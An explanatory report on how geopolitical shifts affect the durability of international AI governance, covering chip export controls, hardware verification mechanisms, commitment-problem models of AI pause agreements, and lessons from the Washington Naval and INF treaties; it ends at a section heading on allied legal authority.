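# Geopolitical change and the durability of international AI governance arrangements

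## What the arrangements are and what it means for them to last

International AI governance arrangements are the rules and agreements through which states try to shape how advanced artificial intelligence develops beyond their own borders. Many of them, whether in force or only proposed, work through hardware. Large AI models are trained and run on specialised processors called AI chips, and "compute" is the processing capacity those chips supply. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and researchers have drafted agreements under which rival states would check each other's chips and data centres. These arrangements depend on which countries make the chips, which of those countries are allies, and how far the rivals fear or need each other, all of which can change. As of December 2026, no verified international limit on AI exists, so the evidence on how long one might last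 comes from chip export controls, arms control, formal models and detailed proposals, which differ greatly in the strength of the evidence they provide.

### Why governance fastens on chips

A government could try to regulate any of the main inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms or compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and carry anywhere. Compute is a physical asset, and Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes it the easiest input to put under controls that others can check.

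*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey from the University of Chester, divides the advantage into three properties. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a lot of equipment and electricity in one place. It is excludable, because a state can stop sellers from supplying it. It is quantifiable, because one can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and treat the total as a rough measure of what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

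Technical progress is weakening these properties, and would do so even if politics did not change. Better algorithms get the same capability from fewer chips. New training methods need less communication between machines, and start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody yet knows whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. Ansari warns that if they do, frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that scattered training works almost as well as centralised training, and still conclude that states could verify rules on data centres.

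Withholding chips works only because so few firms can make them. US companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also lists AMD and Broadcom. The Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that so few firms or states control that they can deny it to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of these chokepoints, scores each stage on a concentration index that reaches its maximum of 10,000 when a market has one seller. Chip-design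 software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and extreme ultraviolet lithography about 10,000. The United States holds some of the chokepoints and its partners hold the rest. China, the main target of the controls, is spending heavily to make its own chips.

This concentration helps anyone who wants to govern AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls it an asset that governments should preserve, since a narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track and leaves fewer factories to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes a scheme that depends on it, in which a treaty body would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging to a controlled building. The scheme assumes that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips, which, according to the paper, is true today and likely to remain so in the coming years.

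### Three kinds of arrangement

An export control is a state's legal restriction on selling listed goods, software or services to named countries or users. A state can use one to deny chips to a rival without the rival's agreement. The United States imposed its main export controls on AI chips in October 2022, tightened them a year later, and is still extending them. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip might still rent time on one in a third country. The latest extension, announced in November by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026), addresses this remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the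 data centre changes how it uses them. It took effect on 19 November and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The controls allow some chip sales to China. The Trump administration has permitted sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, case by case. Congress may tighten the controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that three bills to do so had cleared their last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill by early December, though none was yet law.

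A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around a chip that reports, proves or limits where the chip is or how someone uses it. Only the weaker sort is in use. One example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which is mostly software and, by the company's count, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud firms to adopt it. A program on the customer's servers sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and on the two newest chip generations it also supplies cryptographic proof that the components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). No law backs the requirement. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes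 with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalty for firms that ignore it.

One of the three bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some such mechanism compulsory for exported AI chips. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a "mechanism", so officials might satisfy the law without changing any chips. The method with the most support uses signal delay to check a chip's location. Servers at known places time the chip's replies, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, finds this method affordable and useful for generating leads on smugglers, but adds that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. AI chips that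 would stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence exist only as designs.

A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections, sensors and procedures that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance. None exists for AI. The US–China dialogue on AI sets no limits for either side to check. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a deal to pool resources, such as a joint research body. In their view, states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres may compute but would be able to after five years of serious effort, while rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. Chatham House, the London policy institute, sees the obstacle as political, because the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

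These arrangements need different amounts of consent. The United States can impose an export control on China by itself, though it needs its partners' cooperation for the control to be effective. A reporting feature in a chip requires a cooperative manufacturer and buyers who will accept it. A verification regime needs both rivals to agree at the start and to keep agreeing at each inspection.

### The tools that treaties need most are the least ready

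Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by what they do (monitor, verify or enforce) and grades each for readiness. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or production systems exist. A "near-term" mechanism needs more engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept that no one has a clear way to build. Ansari then matches the mechanisms to four uses: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate, and self-regulation by industry.

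Domestic regulators are well placed to monitor AI computing. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Software that analyzes power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to hide their activity. The mechanisms at the core of a treaty look less promising.

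| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and stores | Currently deployable |
| Upstream supply-chain control | States restrict chipmaking machines and watch factories | Currently deployable; near-term for full production controls |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | The developer logs snapshots of a training run that a checker can replay | Requires R&D |
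| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A sealed guard processor records what the chip did | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops unless someone renews its licence | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | A large training run starts only after all parties sign | Speculative |

The gap exists because each system has to withstand a different kind of cheat. A domestic regulator has legal power over the firms it watches. A treaty partner has to assume that the other side is a state with its own semiconductor laboratories and physical possession of the chips. Nvidia built the security features of its H100 chip to keep cloud customers apart from each other, and they do not protect the chip against physical attack. Ansari proposes a lower standard than perfect security, borrowed from nuclear inspection, which is that tampering should leave marks an inspector can find later. The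 estimate Ansari relies on is 18 months to 4 years for development and then 4 years for the new chips to spread widely enough, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts, and secret work may be further along. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found the same pattern two years earlier, with inspections able to begin at once and nearly everything else needing years of research. The two studies draw on much of the same earlier work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, largely because their scheme does not depend on new chips. It would put special-purpose checking equipment into data centres and add one shared data centre that both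 sides had verified. If that works, it matters less that on-chip features are immature.

For the next several years, a treaty would have to rely on inspections and on control of chipmaking machines. Both are unusually vulnerable to political change. Inspectors can work only where the host government lets them in, and control of the machines works only while few states make them and those states cooperate.

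### What it means to last

Durability is how well an arrangement keeps working after a change in the political conditions under which states made it. Assessing it requires identifying what the arrangement does (keeping chips from a rival, say, or letting each side monitor the other's data centres), which conditions held when it began, and what has changed since. Durability comes in degrees, since an arrangement can lose half its coverage and keep the rest. An arrangement that has not been through a change in political conditions has not yet shown any durability, however old it is.

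Durability is different from compliance, effectiveness and legal permanence, though people easily confuse them. Compliance is whether the parties follow the rules at a given moment. A state may follow every rule today because it is weak and stop next year because it has grown stronger. Effectiveness is whether the arrangement achieves the purpose behind the rules. Before November 2026, a foreign cloud firm could comply with the limits on where it shipped its chips and still undermine their purpose by renting the chips to a Chinese developer. Legal permanence is whether the text has an end date, which may have very little bearing on what happens in practice. BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have governed chip exports worldwide, but the rule stayed on the books until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

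Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs and never expires. Relations then worsen, and every party exceeds the cap, but none withdraws. The treaty is still in force, but it has almost no durability, because its purpose was to limit training and nothing now does so. If the parties still exchange honest declarations about their data centres, the treaty continues to serve whatever part of its purpose was to keep them informed. If no party obeyed the cap even in the first year, the treaty was ineffective from the start, which is different from failing to last.

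The durability of an informal understanding is harder to judge. Suppose officials of two rival states let each other know, with nothing in writing, that neither will interfere with the satellites the other uses to watch its data centres. A crisis then brings sanctions and recalled ambassadors, but both sides leave the satellites alone. By the definition, this understanding is durable even though it has no legal force. But we would also need to know whether the crisis changed the conditions behind the understanding and whether either side could have disabled the other's satellites, because restraint is weak evidence when a state gives up nothing by it. With no text and no inspectors, outsiders would struggle to answer either question, so claims that informal understandings are durable need more evidence than claims about treaties.

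### How arrangements end

The simplest ending is expiry, when the agreed term runs out. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, after which the bar could lapse. Withdrawal is an open decision to leave. Chatham House describes US withdrawals from the World Health Organization and from climate accords. When one state imposes a control alone, the equivalent of withdrawal is repeal, as finally happened to the Diffusion Rule. Suspension means that parties stop applying the rules without ending them, which fits the Diffusion Rule before its repeal.

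A violation is a breach of rules that are still in force. A single violation rarely ends an arrangement, but it does when it is big enough to defeat the arrangement's purpose or when the other parties respond by no longer complying. CSET says the diversion of AI chips to China is indisputable, though its volume is unknown, and the export controls are still in force.

Erosion is the gradual loss of coverage, access or compliance while the arrangement still formally exists. It is the hardest ending to detect because it happens without a change to any document or a specific date. Renting chips abroad eroded the export controls until the remote-access rule addressed it. Each smuggled shipment violates the controls, and enough of them together can also amount to erosion.

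Geopolitical change pushes arrangements towards these endings in three ways. First, a shift in relative power changes what each side could gain by breaking the bargain, and a state that expects to be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Second, a change in alliances opens or closes routes around a control, because different states hold different chokepoints. A coalition such as the US-led Pax Silica, which rests on shared interests in supply chains, may hold only while those interests coincide. Third, as rivalry intensifies, each side treats the other's monitoring as espionage and its controls as an attack, so both allow less access just when each most wants to see what the other is doing.

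## How shifts in relative power break agreements

An agreement between rivals lasts only while it suits both of them. A state that is gaining strength may want better terms after a few years, and its rival can foresee this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to accept the same terms later. Even if neither government is aggressive and both read the situation correctly and want a deal, they may be unable to keep one.

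### The argument, premise by premise

The idea comes from research on why states go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed on each side's chances of winning could divide what they were disputing according to those odds and avoid the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they sometimes fail to do so because neither can commit itself to honoring the division. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that several versions of this problem share one structure, which also appears in coups and civil wars.

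Powell imagines two actors who divide a benefit that arrives afresh in each period, and adds four premises:

1. Neither actor can commit itself to a future division, because no higher authority would enforce one.
2. Each can use force, or some other form of power, to lock in an expected share of the benefit.
3. Using power is wasteful and leaves less to divide.
4. The share that each actor could lock in changes over time.

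A state that is weak today but expects to be strong next year must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could seize now to keep the peace. It can hand over all of this year's benefit, but its promises about later years are less credible, because once it is strong it will reject any division that gives it less than it could take by force. If this year's benefit and the credible part of the later ones add up to less than the rival could seize today, the rival does better to act at once, even if it expects only worse terms later and not an attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

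A party to an AI agreement could use its power by going to war, sabotaging a data centre or attempting a breakout, which is a secret or open move from compliance to prohibited development. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the extreme case in which one state is close to building a superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion is an inference from theory, as no state has yet been in that position.

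### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a rival divide a stake worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Either side can start a conflict, which subtracts 1 from each side's total and gives the winner the entire stream. The leader would win a conflict now with probability 0.7, so starting one now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the leader.

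Suppose next that the leader's chance of winning will fall to 0.4 in a year and stay there. The rival could then get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it will accept no less. The leader can then keep at most 5 from next year on, which is worth 4.5 today. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's stake, waiting is worth at most 5.5 to the leader. Fighting now is worth 6, so the bargain fails.

If the leader's chance will fall only to 0.6, the rival could lock in 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 next year. That would leave the leader as much as 7, worth 6.3 today, and waiting can be worth 7.3. The bargain can hold, and both sides avoid the losses from a conflict.

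Powell states the general condition as an inequality. Write B for the value of the whole stream, M₁ for what the rising side could lock in, M₂ for what the declining side could lock in, and δ for the discount factor, here 0.9. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus the two parties preserve by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − (2 + 6) = 2, the sum of their losses from conflict. A fall to 0.4 makes the left side 2.5, and a fall to 0.6 makes it 0.7.

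The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. An agreement that would break if the leader lost power in one year can survive the same total loss spread over three. Suppose the leader's chance again falls to 0.4, but over three years, through 0.6 and 0.5. The rival can now offer the whole stake for three years and a stream worth 5 after that. This offer is worth about 6.36 to the leader today, more than the 6 it would get by acting. The rival also has no reason to break the deal during those three years, since in each of them the deal is worth more to it than a conflict would be.

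The direction of the shift matters much less. If the leader's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in a year, the rival becomes the declining side. It can get 5 by acting at once and at most 4.6 by waiting, so the bargain fails again. A lead that widens quickly can do as much damage as one that closes quickly, but it gives the rival, rather than the leader, a reason to move early.

Whether a bargain survives also depends on how much each side would lose in a conflict. If each would lose 2 instead of 1, the sudden fall to 0.4 would no longer break the bargain, because acting would be worth only 5 and waiting up to 6.4. When a side would lose little by breaking a bargain, the bargain survives only small shifts in power. This is a problem for AI agreements, because governments have strong reasons to avoid a war between nuclear powers but may expect to lose little by starting a secret training run.

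Sometimes the concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also gives its owner military strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. They may fight if one more concession, such as a mountain pass or a river line, would make the odds jump. Powell shows that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, for example, the odds must shift by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain. An AI capability that suddenly gave its owner a military advantage would cause a similar jump, though nobody knows whether such a threshold exists.

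A bargain can also fail when power is not shifting, because keeping a rival in check costs money every year. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower, who seems to have believed that deterrence would work, worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The parties to an AI agreement would also have to keep paying to monitor each other's data centres.

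### A pause in which time runs short

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines that bill with a shift in power that would not show up in a comparison of the two countries' best AI models. The November 2026 working paper, by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a deal between two countries to pause frontier AI. It is meant to test plans such as one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

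In this scenario, the leader starts six months ahead of the follower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) relies on an estimate of around seven months for the actual US lead over China. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Each month diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, and at the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap because diffusion slows as the gap narrows.

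For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, Gan gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (not Powell's discount factor), G is the gap when the leader halts, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The full model is more complicated because better AI speeds up research and the stock of chips grows.

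Now suppose both countries pause. Neither trains a more capable model, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep acquiring chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme one year into the pause, it has the same capability as before but twice the research capacity, and it catches the paused leader in 8.61 months instead of 12. If both sides comply for two years first, it catches up in 5.74 months.

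The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. This is how long the leader has to act on a rival's breakout before the breakout succeeds. A treaty with a permanent detection standard would risk allowing too much time for detection. Suppose the parties agreed at the outset that finding a secret programme within a year was good enough. If the follower began one at month 12 and inspectors found it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

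The agreement fails well before the window shrinks to nothing, because a shorter window makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's units, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival catches the cheating in time, it restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, since a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at 2.5.

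Inspectors detect cheating at random, at an average rate that the two countries choose and pay for. With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 detections a month is enough for a 32% chance of detection. Halving the window doubles the required rate. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 buys a rate of 0.056 a month, which takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. This period is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Until then, cooperation is "supportable", meaning that both countries can do better by joining and complying than by racing or cheating. By month 24, enough monitoring would still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with a payoff of about 0.7, and both would prefer the 1.0 they could get by racing.

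With a 32% chance of detection, more than two in three attempted breakouts would succeed, and compliance would depend entirely on how a potential cheat weighs the odds. A cautious government might insist on at least an even chance of catching a secret programme. By Gan's formula, that would require a detection rate of 0.058 a month on the first day of the pause. This is already slightly more than either country is willing to pay for, so on these assumptions such a government would never sign.

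### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the model's range) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
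| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never supportable |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never supportable |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the same budget buys a higher rate of detection. Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, although it does nothing to slow a cheating follower. Each country then values cooperation more, finds cheating less tempting and is willing to spend more on inspectors. Gan applies the reduction in risk from a simulation of the 36-month pause to the game, where it lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That is enough to add more than six months.

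In Gan's model, near equals find it harder to agree on a pause than countries further apart, even though neither has much of a lead to lose. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes, and it catches up 4.4 months after the pause begins. That is shorter than the critical window, so the two countries cannot agree to a pause unless monitoring costs less. Halving the cost would be enough for them to begin one. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately, and the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to decide the contest. This matters for the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, because if China closed the gap in compute, it would have less reason to accept a pause on the leader's terms, and in this model the United States would also have less time to catch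 it cheating.

Gan estimates how far other policies could widen the window. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough proxy for hardware restrictions, lengthens the initial catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, a proxy for better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. This difference follows largely from the assumption that a follower owes most of its early progress to the leader's discoveries, and Gan does not account for the cost of either policy.

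The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, the catch-up time would stop falling. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and does not analyse such a deal, but the logic suggests that limiting hardware as well would help a pause on training last.

Gan describes these dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model's calibration is illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the 81% share for diffusion was set to make the equations fit those targets. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to governments' concern for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The model leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which may be a larger obstacle than the expense.

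Gan's conclusions depend heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that a frozen leader suffers a strategic defeat the moment the follower passes it. In the same simulation, however, a leader that ignored the breakout and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, so a breakout matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The second is how risky a mutual race would be. In the game, such a race has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, but the figure is 80% in the simulated scenario that underlies the rest of the paper. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after half a year of safety research. With these inputs, cooperation is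 supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, that window lasts barely three days.

So the figure of 18.9 months deserves little confidence, but the direction of the effect is more robust. In every variation Gan tries that has a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. Doubling the length of the AI takeoff moves the date by less than a week. If compute keeps growing, and more compute speeds up a secret programme, we should expect a pause to become harder to police the longer it lasts.

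### The Washington Naval Treaty

The theory is hard to test against history, because rivals seldom limit their arms by agreement and several things tend to change at once when they stop. The Washington Naval Treaty is one of the better cases, because the parties wrote relative power into its terms. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could have equal tonnage, Japan could have three-fifths as much as either, and France and Italy could each have a third as much.

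Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide in a shipyard, so shifts in naval strength were slow and visible. Powell's theory would lead us to expect a bargain to hold under those conditions, and the Washington Naval Treaty did hold for over a decade. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave, which under the treaty's terms ended the limits for every party two years later.

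A shift in power was part of the reason Japan left the naval treaties. The United States had built well below its allowance, so the Japanese fleet was stronger in practice than the treaty ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits, which meant Japan's relative position was about to get worse even if every party complied. The Japanese navy demanded equality, the Americans and the British refused, and Japan withdrew while its fleet was still comparatively strong.

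But this case also poses a problem for the theory. American industry could build several times as many warships as Japan's, so the treaty held back the United States more than it held back Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation in Washington, had accepted the lower ratio largely for this reason. A government thinking only about long-run power would have kept the limits. By 1934, though, officers who regarded the ratio as a humiliation had driven the treaty's defenders out of the navy's senior posts. Japan also wanted freedom to act in China, where it had seized Manchuria in 1931. Domestic politics explains Japan's decision to abandon the limits at least as well as the naval balance does.

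The commitment problem fits what happened afterwards more closely. With the limits gone, Congress voted in 1940 to expand the US fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners could see that their position would be hopeless within a few years, and Japan attacked in December 1941. The shift in naval power was only one cause, and the American oil embargo that summer had given Japan a more urgent reason to fight. But Japan also acted because it expected to be much weaker soon, and the treaty that had slowed the shift was no longer in force.

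The parties would have far less time with AI than with battleships. Finke notes that the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months.

### The INF Treaty and the state outside

Powell and Gan both write about two sides, but real agreements also have to survive the rise of states that never signed them. The clearest case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

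The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew. American officials had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the weapons that the other two had given up. In 2017 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited both Russia and China.

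China's growth changed the value of the INF Treaty without any action by its two parties, the United States and Russia. Each year the treaty's missile ban put the United States at a greater disadvantage in the western Pacific, and Russia could do nothing within the treaty to make up for that. Russia had a similar complaint about missiles in neighbouring countries. In 2007 the two governments jointly invited other states to join the ban, but China did not. The bilateral treaty gave them nothing to offer China in return for accepting the same limits.

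It is hard to say how much China mattered to the outcome. The official American case for withdrawal, which NATO backed, rested on the Russian violation. But Washington had lived with the alleged violation for more than four years before it announced that it would leave, which suggests that the breach alone was not enough. The record is consistent with the view that the rise of a state outside an agreement can make a party unwilling to keep tolerating, or trying to repair, a violation it had previously put up with.

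An AI treaty would face the same danger. Finke considers a cap on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China, with some less capable states left outside. In the case for withdrawal that Finke regards as representative, one of those outsiders, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build the facilities, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. International law allows a state to leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be a likely way to meet them. Signatories would want a notice period short enough to let them respond.

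The parties to the INF Treaty could not stop China, which was not a party, from building missiles. Signatories to an AI treaty could deny an outsider advanced chips, but only while they controlled the chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

### Foresight, uncertainty and the confident leader

Governments can see many shifts coming and could bargain over them in advance, but foresight alone does not help. In the worked example, the leader acts because both sides know exactly how far its chance will fall. Bargaining can help by changing the shift itself, whether by slowing it down, breaking it into steps or having the rising state give up part of the source of its new strength. European powers once did something like this with territory, when a state that made gains let its neighbours make compensating ones. Gan suggests comparable terms for a pause, including a detection standard that tightens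 over time and an earlier restart. This approach suits shifts that the parties can control, but it does less for an agreement between two countries when the change comes from a third country or an unexpected technical advance.

Uncertainty about who will lead could also favour restraint. Suppose the leader in the worked example is unsure whether its chance will fall to 0.4 next year or stay at 0.7. Waiting remains the better choice unless the leader is more than about 81% certain of the fall. A state that might be either ahead or behind next year has less reason to gamble now. Similarly, in Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain and France kept making concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and Britain chose war as it became confident that it could not satisfy him.

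Other writers think uncertainty is the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that disagree about this. Sarah Kreps expects the risk of miscalculation to be greatest during a long period of uncertainty before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the hazard, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is about to break through could prompt a preventive attack even if no breakthrough is coming.

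These positions can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. When neither side knows who will be ahead in three years, both have a reason to insure themselves through an agreement. But if they don't know whether their rival has already broken the agreement, they have a reason to strike or to race. An AI treaty would work best if it reduced uncertainty about violations without reducing uncertainty about who will be ahead, but inspectors good enough to find a secret programme would probably also learn who was winning.

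The strongest objection to the case for an agreement is that the leader may expect to win outright. Gan's leader joins because it values a race at 1.0 and a pause at 2.5, and both figures assume that it would end up with half of whatever control advanced AI confers. If it instead expected complete control after a race and only half under an agreement, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, a race would be worth 2.2 to it. It would still slightly prefer a pause that cost nothing to monitor, but it would spend no more than 0.3 on monitoring. Deterring its own breakout would take about nine times that, so no agreement could start.

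It is open to dispute whether a leading state should be confident that AGI would give it complete control. Fearon, in another of the essays from Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or protect itself fully against retaliation. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disperse its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, the leading state could not gain complete control, and understanding this would give it more reason to negotiate. But its decision to sign depends on what its government believes at the time, and the most optimistic forecasts will come from the companies whose work the agreement would stop.

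## How export controls depend on allies staying aligned

Many of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain lie outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so American export controls work only if those governments keep similar rules in force. After Washington imposed its controls in October 2022, a US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the remark.

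### Why one defection can matter so much

A chip has to pass through every stage of production, so in principle denying a rival one stage is enough. But China already makes some of what it needs, and the controls hold it back mainly at the few stages where it has no good substitute. Lithography is the clearest example. Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 CSIS paper. If the Netherlands lifted its restrictions on ASML, other members of the coalition could keep blocking their own stages, but their controls would do much less to hold China back.

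Where a stage has several sellers in different countries, all of them have to restrict sales for export controls to work. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan compete to sell equipment to the same factories. If one stops selling to China and the other replaces it, the first company loses business with little effect on China.

### Who bears the cost

Every member of the coalition benefits if the controls slow China's military use of AI, even if its own firms give up no sales. The losses fall on a few firms and their home countries. Each government therefore has a reason to hope that the others will impose the restrictions.

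ASML shows how large the losses can be. Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, puts China's share of total sales, which include servicing, at 29.1% in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026. The United States, which is pressing the Dutch government to give up ASML's sales to China, provided a smaller share of the company's revenue in 2025, roughly 16%.

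Export controls also cost American firms sales. Applied Materials, like Japan's Tokyo Electron, gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. American toolmakers resent that US law bars them from serving some Chinese factories that their foreign competitors can still serve.

People disagree about whether ASML would gain in the long run by limiting its sales to China. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps it ahead of Chinese rivals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Both claims could be true, in which case ASML would lose the revenue either now, by limiting sales, or later, to Chinese competitors.

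### What allied governments can legally do

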